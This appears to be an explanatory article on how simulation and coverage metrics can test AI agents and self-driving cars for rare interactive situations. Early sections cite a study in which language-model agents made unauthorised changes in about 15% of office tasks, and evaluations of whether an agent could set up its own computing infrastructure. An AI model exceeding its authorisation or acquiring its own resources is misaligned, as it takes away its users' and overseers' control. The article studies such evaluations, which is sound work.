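# Can simulation generate the rare interactive situations that agent evaluations miss?

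## What separates a rare interaction from a rare object

Simulation-based evaluation tests an AI agent in an artificial environment before or alongside its real-world use. The agent may be a self-driving car, or a language model that books flights, answers customers or negotiates prices for someone. In simulation, developers can stage a crash without hurting anyone and run the same minute of traffic thousands of times. They also use it to test situations so rare that they might take years to appear on a road or in a chat log.

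Some situations are rare because of an object, such as a sofa on a motorway. Others are rare because ordinary people and vehicles respond to one another in an unusual order. Simulators can place a sofa anywhere, but it is much less clear whether they can produce rare interactions in which the other parties behave as real ones would.

### Why fixed test sets miss rare situations

The agent under test is the driving system or AI agent whose behaviour an evaluation judges. In most evaluations, a developer writes or records a fixed set of scenarios, runs the agent through each one and scores the results. Every new version of the agent faces the same scenarios, so developers can compare scores across versions.

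*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 office tasks each, for a total of 2,211 runs. The models reached the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, and in 15.2% they made a change that the user had not authorised. A failure that occurs in about one run in seven is hard to overlook. But if a failure has a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring in any run, a test of 2,211 runs would miss it about 80% of the time.

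Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A behaviour that never appears in testing can therefore still occur daily in deployment.

Adding rare situations to a test set has limited value, because people can add only those that somebody has already imagined or recorded.

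### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent gets through n independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the largest value that the record leaves plausible. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher than that, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

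Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model makes no unauthorised changes in 201 office tasks, we can be 95% confident that its rate of such changes is below about 1.5%, provided the tasks are a fair sample of its future work. Showing with the same confidence that an agent's failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million encounters without a failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule to 1975 and describes its use in drug regulation, where it sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial experienced.

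*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to cars. Human drivers in the United States had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that it did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths.

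Those distances looked out of reach in 2016, but by June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, it had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than it estimates average human drivers would have had on comparable streets. Waymo still does not report fatal crashes separately, because the mileage is too small for a statistically significant comparison. The 275 million miles also apply only to a fleet with no deaths, and one death raises the requirement to about 435 million.

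The rule's weak point is its assumption that trials are independent and equally likely to fail, which requires that neither the agent nor the world changes. Waymo pools the miles from successive software releases because splitting them up would weaken the statistics, so its record covers several related versions of its driving software. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, concedes that such assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a check on whether a claim would hold even under the best possible conditions. Many claims fail that check. The post also objects that Kalra and Paddock treated a car as if only its mileage were known, when any developer has reasons for confidence before the first mile.

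When a task has several steps, the same record of zero successes can support very different conclusions, depending on whether a failure sends the agent back to the start. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous project, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Evaluators divide the project into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and count how often it succeeds. If an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and every failure in real use would send it back to the start, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the project within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent would instead keep each milestone it had passed, they can make the same claim for only ten attempts.

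Both figures depend on the assumption that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was from the prepared state. The test does not check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a small counterexample, illustrated here with hypothetical numbers. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing each of two milestones when tested from a fresh start. If the chances are independent, it passes both one time in a million. If success at both depends on a single hidden condition that holds or fails for the whole attempt, it passes both one time in a thousand.

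Developers can learn more from a small test by measuring more than whether each query passes or fails. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each query would draw a harmful output from the model, even when the outputs they had seen were harmless. They then extrapolated from the ten highest values to the highest value in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk in 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Regardless of the model, the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and in the misuse experiments the simulated attackers did not adjust their next query to the last answer. The design therefore does not cover a customer or driver who responds to the agent.

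### The curse of rarity

Rarity also makes learning harder. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the central difficulty for self-driving cars is that dangerous events are very rare and driving involves a very large number of variables, including weather, road layout, and the behaviour of everyone nearby. As a result, most of the available data contain almost no information about dangerous events.

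A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Their argument assumes that only dangerous events carry information about that direction and that the contributions of ordinary driving average out to zero. An estimate from all the data is then still correct on average, but the ordinary examples add noise and no signal. If their individual contributions are as large as those of the dangerous events, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate from the dangerous events alone, where ρ is the share of events that are dangerous. If one event in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large.

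Liu and Feng acknowledge that the conditions of this theorem hold only approximately, and most closely at the start of training. Even so, the imbalance is a practical problem, because methods for correcting unbalanced data usually handle ratios up to about a thousand to one, while safety-critical driving data often exceed a million to one. The problem gets worse as cars improve, since a safer car has fewer dangerous encounters per mile to learn from.

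*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of the argument, separates this problem from the older "curse of dimensionality", the explosive growth in the amount of data needed as the number of variables rises. Each problem interferes with the usual solution to the other. Deep learning handles many variables well but learns poorly when informative examples are rare. Engineers have long made rare events artificially common and then corrected the result with an importance weight, a factor that undoes the exaggeration, but the corrected estimates can become very unstable as the number of variables grows. Many of the existing approaches therefore handled only short stretches of driving with few moving road users.

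The 2022 version adds that collecting only crashes is not enough, because near misses are just as informative about what prevents a crash.

Liu and Feng mention that danger can arise when a car misidentifies an unknown object or wrongly predicts where a pedestrian will go. In their theorem these are the same problem, since both have a low probability. But they are very different problems for anyone trying to create the event deliberately.

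### Two kinds of rarity

A rare object is an unusual thing or condition in the scene that does not depend on what the agent under test does. For example, a mattress lying just past a bend in a motorway at dusk was there before the car arrived and would have been there for any other car.

A rare interaction is an unusual sequence of actions by two or more parties, each responding to the others. Suppose a self-driving car signals and starts to move into a gap in the next lane. The driver behind the gap speeds up to close it, so the car straightens out. The driver then brakes to let the car in, but as it starts to move over again, the driver loses patience and accelerates. Each of these moves is common, but the sequence is rare, and it would have ended at the second step if the car had stayed in its lane.

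Customer service has both rare objects and rare interactions. A rare object might be an order whose timestamp is ambiguous because it was placed at 1:30 a.m. on the night the clocks went back, when that time occurred twice. A rare interaction might begin with a customer asking for a refund on a kettle. The agent offers a voucher as a gesture of goodwill. The customer accepts it, then quotes the offer as an admission that the kettle was faulty and asks for the refund as well. The agent stands by its earlier words and pays. The customer could make this argument only because of how the agent had worded its offer.

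In a simulation of either story, the driver or the customer is a simulated counterpart, meaning any party other than the agent under test that the simulator controls. A counterpart is an opponent if its aims conflict with the agent's. The driver is probably just indecisive, not an opponent.

### The probability of an episode

The difference becomes exact once one writes down the probability of a whole episode, from the opening scene to the end:

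P(episode) = S(s) × ∏ₜ [ A(aₜ | hₜ) × C₁(c₁ₜ | hₜ) × … × Cₖ(cₖₜ | hₜ) ]

Here s is the starting scene, S(s) is the probability of meeting it, and hₜ is the history up to moment t. A is the probability that the agent under test chooses aₜ given that history, and C₁ to Cₖ are the corresponding probabilities for the choices of the k counterparts. The sign ∏ denotes the product over all moments. The formula assumes that the parties choose simultaneously and that the rest of the world is deterministic. A random event, such as a gust of wind or a network fault, would add another factor.

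The probability of a rare object, such as the mattress, depends only on S. Replacing the agent with a new version changes A but leaves the mattress exactly as common as before. The probability of a rare interaction depends on A at every step, so a new version can change how common the interaction is.

Suppose that one drive in 100 brings a self-driving car to a suitable gap, that its current software gives way in one out of ten contests for such a gap, and that one driver in 1,000 closes the gap, reopens it and closes it again. This episode then happens once in a million drives. If the developer ships an update that never gives way once it has started to change lanes, the episode no longer occurs. Instead, the driver who speeds up meets a car that continues its lane change, and the old version's logs contain no example of that.

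Recorded interactions therefore go out of date in a way that recorded objects do not. In log replay, a form of simulation, the other parties repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent under test does. In the formula, this means giving each recorded move a probability of one and ignoring the history. Log replay works as long as the agent behaves like the car that made the recording. If the agent does something else, the other vehicles still respond to what the original car did. Reactive simulation avoids this problem by having the other parties respond to the agent, but someone must then supply those responses.

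Many simulators model other drivers crudely. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) found that popular traffic simulators typically move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recordings. Simple rules reproduce the general flow of traffic well enough, but they capture poorly how individual drivers differ and adapt to each other, which is what produces the indecisive driver.

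Rahmani and colleagues make a related distinction between methods for modelling drivers. Single-agent methods learn the behaviour of one vehicle and treat everyone else as part of the environment. Multi-agent methods model how the parties' decisions depend on each other. One argument for the simpler single-agent approach is that real drivers cannot see other people's intentions either and must guess from their movements. A simulator can also put a copy of a single-agent model in every vehicle, but models that learned separately will not necessarily respond to each other as people do.

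### Counting the combinations

Interactions also multiply faster than objects, at least on a simple count. If a simulator can place each of 10,000 objects in any of 20 positions on the road under any of 10 lighting conditions, it can make 2 million scenes, and each new object adds 200 more. If four parties, the agent under test and three other road users, each choose among five manoeuvres at three decision points, they make 12 choices, which gives 5¹² possible sequences, or about 244 million. Adding a fifth party multiplies that number by 125.

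Computers could still run all 244 million tests. At one second per test, they would take one machine nearly eight years, or a thousand machines less than three days. But if each manoeuvre can begin at any of four moments, every choice has 20 options and the total rises to about 4 × 10¹⁵ tests, which would take the thousand machines about 130,000 years.

Interactions differ from objects more because they depend on the agent than because there are more of them. A tester does not control the agent's three choices. If the agent always acts the same way after the same history, only the nine choices of the other road users remain free, which gives 5⁹ sequences, or just under 2 million. That is almost exactly the number of object scenes, and putting two objects in each scene instead of one would raise the number of scenes to about 200 billion. But the 2 million sequences are a particular subset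 of the 244 million, and the next version of the agent leads to a different subset.

### How far the distinction holds

Most of those 244 million sequences are irrelevant to testing. In many, the vehicles never come near each other, and many more differ only in details that change nothing. Testers therefore group similar situations into scenario classes and measure coverage, which is the share of relevant classes, or of their total probability, that a set of tests contains. Grouping makes the numbers manageable, but it can put situations with different outcomes in the same class. That risk is greater for interactions, because half a second can separate a near miss from a crash.

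A more serious objection is that dangerous interactions are often simple. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 169 rear-end injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles its cars drove. Together these make up more than half of the injury crashes in its breakdown by type, and neither kind requires an elaborate sequence of events. Waymo also says that its cars, which drive millions of miles a week, regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles and drivers who run red lights. A developer who simulated only two-party conflicts like these would cover a large part of the harm.

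In the same figures, however, Waymo's mix of crashes differs from that of human drivers. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than in the human estimate, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, only 48% fewer. Intersections account for about 41% of the injury crashes in the human estimate and 9% of Waymo's, while the front-to-rear share rises from 17% to 53%. The counts ignore fault and do not separate cases in which another driver hit the Waymo car from those in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle, so they do not explain why front-to-rear crashes fell less. They are still consistent with the formula. A different driver on the same streets has a different mix of accidents, and tests built around the old mix would mostly cover situations where the new driver rarely fails.

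A rare object can also start an interaction, as when the mattress makes one driver brake and another swerve. Even recognising an object takes time. Liu and Feng note that a single misclassified camera frame may do no harm, while a run of them can lead to danger. Which frames the camera captures depends on how the car has been moving. The starting scene also depends partly on the agent, since a car that avoids motorways meets fewer mattresses on them.

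The distinction is therefore one of degree. The formula suggests measuring it by swapping one version of the agent for another and seeing how much the probability of the situation changes. That probability hardly changes for the timestamp on the night the clocks go back, but rewording one sentence can make the kettle refund impossible. Most real situations fall between these two.

### Four tests for a simulator

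A simulator has to do four things before one can say that it covers a situation.

A simulator must be able to represent a situation to generate it. If simulated drivers can only follow a lane or change lanes, no amount of computing will produce one who starts a lane change and abandons it halfway. Adding that behaviour may require a new model of the driver, whereas a missing object is usually easy to add to the simulator's catalogue.

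A simulator must actually produce the rare situation. An event can be possible in a simulator and still never happen, because the simulator draws on ordinary behaviour and so reproduces the event's real-world rarity. A developer can place a rare object, such as a mattress, directly in the scene, but to get a particular interaction, the developer has to steer several parties towards it while the agent under test makes its own choices.

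A simulation of a rare interaction must give the other parties plausible reactions. Steering the simulation toward collisions makes this harder, since the easiest way to cause one is to have a simulated driver do something no real driver would do. If an agent fails against such a driver, we may learn nothing about how it would perform on real roads. This requirement hardly applies to a stationary object, but it applies fully to the drivers who swerve around it.

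The simulator must also assign a probability to the situation. A simulator that meets only the other three requirements can still find faults worth fixing, but a developer cannot use it to estimate whether a fault will appear once a week or once a century. The developer can count mattresses in recordings of real roads, and the count stays useful when the software changes. Interactions with a new version of the agent have not been recorded yet, so their probability has to be estimated from the simulated counterparts, and any error in the counterparts' reactions carries over into the estimate.

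## How scenario coverage can be measured

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how many of the important situations a simulator has produced. The same set of tests can score 100% on one measure and 26% on another. Most of the measures work better for rare objects than for rare interactions.

### Three meanings of coverage

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 on ways to find dangerous driving situations. It distinguishes three meanings of "coverage": the share of possible scenarios that a search has explored, the share of dangerous scenarios that it has found, and the share of the driving system's underlying deficiencies, and the conditions that trigger them, that it has exposed.

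Suppose a tester simulates cars that cut in ahead of the agent under test, and runs every combination of speed and gap size on a fine grid. The exploration is nearly complete, but the tester may still miss some dangerous scenarios. For example, measuring danger by the time left before the agent hits the vehicle ahead ignores collisions from the side. And if every simulated car keeps a constant speed, no test will show that the agent copes badly with a driver who cuts in and then brakes.

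Zhang and colleagues consider the share of deficiencies the most important of the three for safety. It is also very hard to measure because nobody knows how many deficiencies a system has. Zhang and colleagues found no explicit metric for it in the papers they reviewed. Most coverage measures count exploration instead, because developers can count it directly.

### Counting tags and classes

The simplest measures count how many scenario classes from a list appear in the data. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) proposed four such measures and tried them on drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings cover more than 40,000 km of driving, and the researchers studied the surroundings of nearly 110,000 vehicles in turn. Software sorted the events around each vehicle into ten categories, such as another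 vehicle cutting in, and attached tags such as "truck" or "decelerating".

Their tag-based measure is

coverage = [ Σ min(n, N(L, C)) ] / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios in category C that carry tag L, n is the number of examples the developer wants of each, and the sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category. Taking the smaller of n and N(L, C) stops thousands of examples of a common pairing from making up for a lack of rare ones. With 18 tags and ten categories there were 180 pairings, and the recordings contained at least ten examples of each. Coverage was therefore 100% for n = 10. It was lower for n = 100, since some pairings were scarce. For instance, the data held only 12 cases of a car changing lane ahead of another vehicle while some neighbouring vehicle moved to the right.

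The other three measures look for moments and vehicles that no category describes:

- Time coverage is the number of recorded moments that fall inside at least one scenario, divided by the number of all moments.
- Actor coverage is the number of relevant vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario, divided by the number of all relevant vehicles. The developer decides which are relevant, for example all those that come within 50 metres.
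- Actor-over-time coverage takes, for each relevant vehicle, the share of its time nearby during which it belongs to a scenario, and averages these shares.

Time coverage was about 75%. The rest of the time, there was no neighbouring vehicle, or none was doing anything on the list. Adding one category, "no leading vehicle", would raise the score to 100% without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that a list with only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also score 100%. Software can also raise the score by detecting scenarios that aren't there.

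De Gelder and colleagues also distinguish coverage, which is whether each relevant aspect of driving appears in the data, from completeness, which is whether the data contain all the relevant details. If the drones lost track of some motorcycles, the data would be less complete, but coverage would stay at 100% as long as the remaining recordings contained every category with every tag. They leave measuring completeness to future research.

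Counting scenarios by category can leave out how the drivers respond to each other. The motorway data contain 819 merges into an occupied lane. A merge in which the driver behind closed the gap, reopened it and closed it again would count the same as one in which the driver made room. If the merging car gave up, the episode would not count as a merge, because that category requires a completed lane change.

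A longer list of classes can include more of this detail. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, built classes from yes-or-no features, such as whether a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. With n independent features there are 2ⁿ classes, so three features make eight classes, and one recorded drive covers 12.5% of them. Real features depend on each other, since a car cannot change lane on a single-lane road. The researchers therefore arranged the features in a tree and counted only the combinations that the tree permits. Their measure is

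scenario class coverage = classes observed / classes the tree permits

The researchers tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 100 five-minute runs. Each run had random weather and up to 200 vehicles. They analysed each run once from each vehicle's viewpoint, which gave 113,767 stretches of driving totalling 1,104 hours.

| Features that define the classes | Share of classes observed |
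|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Relations to moving vehicles and pedestrians | 72% |
| Both of these together | 48% |
| Full tree, including weather, time of day and traffic density | 26% |

All four figures come from the same simulated traffic. Part of the decline occurs because a longer list is harder to complete, but the simulated drivers also kept repeating the same few behaviors. When the classes combined the road with the moving traffic, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three-quarters of all the stretches. On multi-lane roads, overtaking occurred in only 0.25% of the stretches.

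The tree also omits some of the behaviour that matters most for interactions. For example, Schallau and colleagues left out who has priority at roundabouts because they could not extract that information from their simulation setup with reasonable effort. A class missing from the tree is counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so leaving it out never lowers the score.

### Counting combinations

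Combination coverage gives up on testing every full sequence and counts small groups of choices instead. In the earlier traffic example, four parties made 12 choices with five options each, which allowed about 244 million sequences. There are only 66 ways to pick two of the 12 choices, and each has 5 × 5 = 25 possible outcomes, which makes 1,650 pairs. In general, m choices with v options each contain

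C(m, k) × vᵏ

combinations of size k, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the m choices. Coverage is the share of these that appear in at least one test.

Each test of the 12 choices contains 66 pairs, so covering all 1,650 pairs takes at least 25 tests. In practice, a well-designed set needs a few dozen tests. Such a set will catch any failure that depends on only two of the choices.

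Tests often miss failures that need three particular choices. The 12 choices allow 27,500 combinations of three, and each test includes 220 of them, so 40 tests can include at most 8,800, or 32%. If every combination of three is equally likely to be the cause of a failure, the tests will miss the failure at least 68% of the time. Forty tests can include at most 6.4% of the combinations of four.

The driver who closes a gap, reopens it and closes it again is an example of a three-choice failure. A set of tests can include every pair of these choices without including the full sequence. In one test, the driver might close the gap and then reopen it. In another, the driver might reopen the gap and then close it. In a third, the driver might close the gap at the first and last decision points but leave the lane in between.

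The CARLA results of Schallau and colleagues show a similar gap. On multi-lane roads they tracked four features: oncoming traffic, a crossing pedestrian, a vehicle ahead, and overtaking. Every pair occurred together at least once. But five of the 16 possible combinations of present and absent features never occurred, and all five included overtaking.

The agent under test makes three of the 12 choices, and 750 of the 1,650 pairs include at least one of those three. The tester does not control them, so some of these 750 pairs may be impossible with the current software but become possible after an update.

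### When a list of classes is long enough

Tags and combinations do not help to decide whether the list of scenario classes is complete. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treated this as a coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to collect every type of item at least once. Each recorded scenario is a draw, and each scenario class is a type of item.

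The method starts by counting how often each known class occurs in real driving data. It then adds a hypothetical unseen class with an assumed probability p_new and scales down the other probabilities to compensate. A computer draws scenarios at random from this enlarged list until every class has appeared, and repeats this many times. S is the number of draws that is enough to see every class in, say, 95% of the runs. If developers have recorded more than S scenarios without finding a new class, they conclude that their list contains every class with a probability of at least p_new.

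Hauer and colleagues used simulation because no exact formula was available, but for large S a good approximation is

P(all classes seen) ≈ ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢS))

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. The rarest classes dominate this product. If the hypothetical class is much rarer than all the others, S is about 3/p_new, which is the rule of three again. In their experiments, a list of 15 motorway classes and a p_new of one in 1,000 required 2,991 scenarios, and a list of 45 classes required 3,001. A list of 30 city classes required 46,007, because some of its known classes had a probability of only one in 10,000. Three of their four lists used invented frequencies.

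*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to categories that a neural network had found by itself. It used the same motorway recordings as de Gelder and colleagues, cut into three-second clips with up to nine vehicles. The network sorted 9,841 training clips into a preset number of categories by the vehicles' positions and speeds. The table gives the number of clips needed for 95% confidence.

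| Categories in use | p_new = 1 in 1,000 | p_new = 1 in 10,000 | p_new = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

This is consistent with Hauer's result that the number of classes made little difference, although Roßberg and colleagues read it as a contradiction. Under the formula, more categories require more data only if some of them are very rare. A category with a single clip among 9,841 has an estimated probability of about one in 10,000, so seeing it again with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 clips, which is close to the figure for 128 categories. In the right-hand column, the hypothetical class is rarer than any known one, so the number of categories no longer matters.

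The dataset had 14,058 clips, including those held back for testing, which is enough only for the top left cell. Even this result applies to an artificial mix of traffic, because the researchers balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common. The figures are also approximate, because the researchers ran 100,000 simulated collections for each estimate, when their precision target would have required trillions.

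The method requires independent observations and constant class probabilities. It also does not cover classes rarer than p_new, even if there are many of them. A thousand unseen classes, each with a probability of one in a million, would together account for one encounter in a thousand.

The assumption of fixed probabilities fits interactions poorly, because their frequencies change with the agent. Hauer and colleagues conclude that developers must generate new tests for each version of a driving system. By the same reasoning, developers need to recount the frequency of each class of interaction after each major update to an agent.

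### Estimating the probability of the unseen

A developer can estimate the total probability of all missing classes instead of asking whether one hypothetical class is missing. Statisticians call this total the missing mass. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes it as the chance that the next observation will belong to a class not seen before.

The standard estimate comes from I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 and built on an idea of Alan Turing's:

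missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once. Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 encounters into classes and 120 classes contain a single encounter each. The estimated missing mass is 120/10,000, or 1.2%, so roughly one in every 83 further encounters should belong to a new class.

Classes already seen carry information about unseen ones. If we remove one of the 10,000 encounters at random and treat it as the next to occur, its class is new only if it appears nowhere among the other 9,999, which is true of exactly 120 encounters. The algebra gives the same answer. A class with probability p contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of f₁/n. These differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to one for a rare class.

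The 1.2% estimate may have a large error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, so with 10,000 encounters the typical error could be as large as 0.8 percentage points. Most distributions will give a smaller error, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that no estimator can keep the relative error small for every distribution. If no class has occurred exactly once, for example, the formula gives a missing mass of zero, when the true value may be 0.01% or 0.0001%, which have very different consequences for safety.

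Seeing a class once may also be too little to test an agent on it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to the total probability of all classes seen fewer than τ times:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all classes x with fewer than τ observations

When τ = 1, the total probability of classes seen fewer than τ times is the ordinary missing mass. The data came from body-worn motion sensors and 275 hospital admissions. With τ = 5 and finely divided classes, about 95% of the estimated probability was in classes with too little data. This estimate used the observed frequencies, which give unseen classes a probability of zero, so the 95% covers only classes seen one to four times. Any probability assigned to unseen classes would be additional.

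Pal and colleagues also show that measured coverage depends heavily on how the data are divided into classes. In one set of sensor recordings, dividing 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement produced 78 classes, and a larger share of classes had too little data, although the recordings were the same. A developer who put every encounter in its own class would make f₁ equal to n and the missing mass 100%, while one who put all encounters in a single class called "traffic" would get a missing mass of zero.

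### The trap of applying Good-Turing to a simulator

If a developer applies the formula to simulated encounters, which are easy to generate, instead of to recordings, the result estimates what the simulator has yet to produce. It does not cover classes of encounter that exist in the world but that the simulator cannot produce.

In an invented example, 2% of real encounters involve a driver who starts a lane change and abandons it, but the simulated drivers finish every lane change they start. After 10,000 simulated encounters, 120 classes have appeared once, so the estimated chance that the next simulated encounter belongs to a new class is 1.2%. After a million encounters, only 50 classes have appeared once, and the estimate falls to 0.005%. That is a good estimate for the simulator, but the simulator still lacks at least 2% of real encounters.

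*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies AI systems that search for new knowledge, such as proofs or molecules, and learn from their own successes. It shows that the Good-Turing formula, applied to one batch of a system's output, measures how varied that batch is, not how likely the system is to make a valid discovery that nobody has made before. The paper does not discuss traffic simulators, but a scenario generator works the same way when its developers retrain it on the scenarios that proved useful.

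Avestimehr and colleagues also show that a generator that learns only from its own accepted output can settle on its early finds and become less and less likely to produce anything else. The number of classes seen once may then fall because the generator has become repetitive, and the developer could mistake this for near-complete coverage. Tying each new version of the generator to a fixed, broad starting distribution prevents this narrowing, but it does not add anything the starting distribution lacked. To fill those gaps, they suggest other sources, including human experts.

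The number of runs needed to find more scenario classes rises steeply, even when the generator can produce them. If the probabilities of the classes follow a power law with exponent α greater than one, the number of runs needed to find D different classes grows in proportion to D^α. With α = 2, finding twice as many classes takes four times as many runs.

A developer can avoid the trap by sampling real encounters. The simplest way is to sort them into classes and count those whose class the simulator has never produced. If 310 of 10,000 encounters fall into such classes, the simulator lacks about 3.1% of real encounters, give or take 0.3 percentage points. The people sorting them need a "none of the known classes" option, or the count will leave out the encounters nobody expected.

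For interactions, the result applies only to the agent version that made the recordings. The count also gives little information about dangerous situations, because a sample of 10,000 ordinary encounters will contain few or none.

### Checking a simulator against later incidents

A developer could measure coverage of dangerous scenarios by comparing the simulator's output with real incidents. The developer would first fix a list of scenario classes and store everything the simulator had produced up to a certain date. Over the following year, investigators would assign each incident in the field to a class without knowing what the simulator had produced. The score would be recall, the share of the classes assigned to incidents that were already in the stored output.

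In a hypothetical example, incidents in the year after the cut-off fall into 50 classes, of which 32 involve rare objects and 18 involve rare interactions.

| Type of class | Classes among later incidents | Already simulated | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare objects | 32 | 30 | 94% |
| Rare interactions | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| All | 50 | 35 | 70% |

Publishing only the overall score of 70% would hide the simulator's weakness with interactions. The score would also rise if the next year brought more incidents with objects, even if the simulator had not improved. The samples are small, but the gap between objects and interactions is too large to be due to chance. If we treat the classes as random samples, the 95% confidence intervals are 79% to 99% for objects and 10% to 53% for interactions.

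Recall by class can also differ from recall by incident. If the 18 interaction classes accounted for 60 incidents, and 42 of those belonged to the five classes the simulator produced, recall would be 28% by class and 70% by incident. Recall by class shows how much of the variety is missing, while recall by incident shows how much of the harm the simulator covered.

Testing a simulator against real incidents is biased against good simulators. When a simulation reveals a fault, developers usually fix it, which prevents the incident that would have counted in the simulator's favour. The remaining incidents are disproportionately ones the simulator missed. Developers could reduce this bias by including difficult encounters that the agent handled well, or by testing the simulator on incidents from a company that had not used it.

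Recall can also overstate how useful a simulator is. A simulator that produced every conceivable movement of every vehicle would have a recall of 100% and be useless, because nobody could find the important scenarios among the rest. Recall therefore means little without the number of scenarios generated and the share of them that real drivers might plausibly produce. It also matters whether an agent that failed on the road failed in the simulated version too. If it passed, the simulator had produced the right class of scenario with the wrong details.

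None of the 86 papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed had validated its coverage results against the real world. The closest was a study that derived a catalogue of pre-crash situations from traffic rules and possible collision types, and compared it with a database of ordinary driving and with official test rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking such catalogues against accident databases. If a catalogue's writers already knew about those accidents, this would be a weaker test than measuring the share of later incidents that the catalogue includes.

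### Defining a class of interaction

All of these measures need a rule for deciding when two situations are the same. A rough rule is easy to find for objects, since most people would put two mattresses on a motorway in one class. Interactions can be classed by several reasonable rules, which give very different scores.

Many lists classify conflicts by their geometry. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 95 traffic conflicts from a large American study of everyday driving. The list first separates incidents with a single driver from those between vehicles travelling in the same direction, in opposite directions, turning or crossing. It then divides these groups into 13 types, such as rear-end and head-on. People watched camera clips of about ten seconds and marked which conflicts occurred in each. The researchers used these labels to train a vision-language model,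 which labelled many more clips. They then trained a small model that needs little computation to predict the same labels from data the vehicle's software had already computed.

Geometry is visible on camera and accident investigators also use it, so the same classes work for simulations, recordings and incidents. But geometry leaves out most of what makes an interaction unusual. For example, the indecisive driver would probably fall into the same class as a driver who drifted sideways while looking at a phone.

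A second rule could group situations by who yields at each moment. The indecisive driver refuses to yield, then yields, then refuses again. If one of two parties yields at each of three moments, there are eight possible patterns. A computer can identify them from the vehicles' movements if it knows which drivers wanted the same piece of road. This rule would separate the indecisive driver from one who blocks the gap throughout.

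The order of actions adds information that the outcome lacks. If the driver behind sped up after the car signalled, the driver may have been responding to the signal. If the driver sped up first, the closing gap was a coincidence, and signalling earlier might have prevented the conflict. Schallau and colleagues' formal language can express such sequences. Their rule for a lane change, for example, stores a vehicle's starting lane and checks whether the vehicle is later in a different one.

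The hardest rule to apply is the one that sorts situations by what each party believes about the others. One driver may accelerate because the car seems to have given up, and another to keep it out. Their movements can be identical until the car tries again, when the first driver brakes and the second does not. These classes are easy to count in simulation if the simulated counterpart has an explicit variable for the belief, but someone classifying a recording has to guess. For example, a customer who cites a goodwill voucher as proof that a kettle was faulty may be sincere or bluffing, and the chat log could be the same in both cases.

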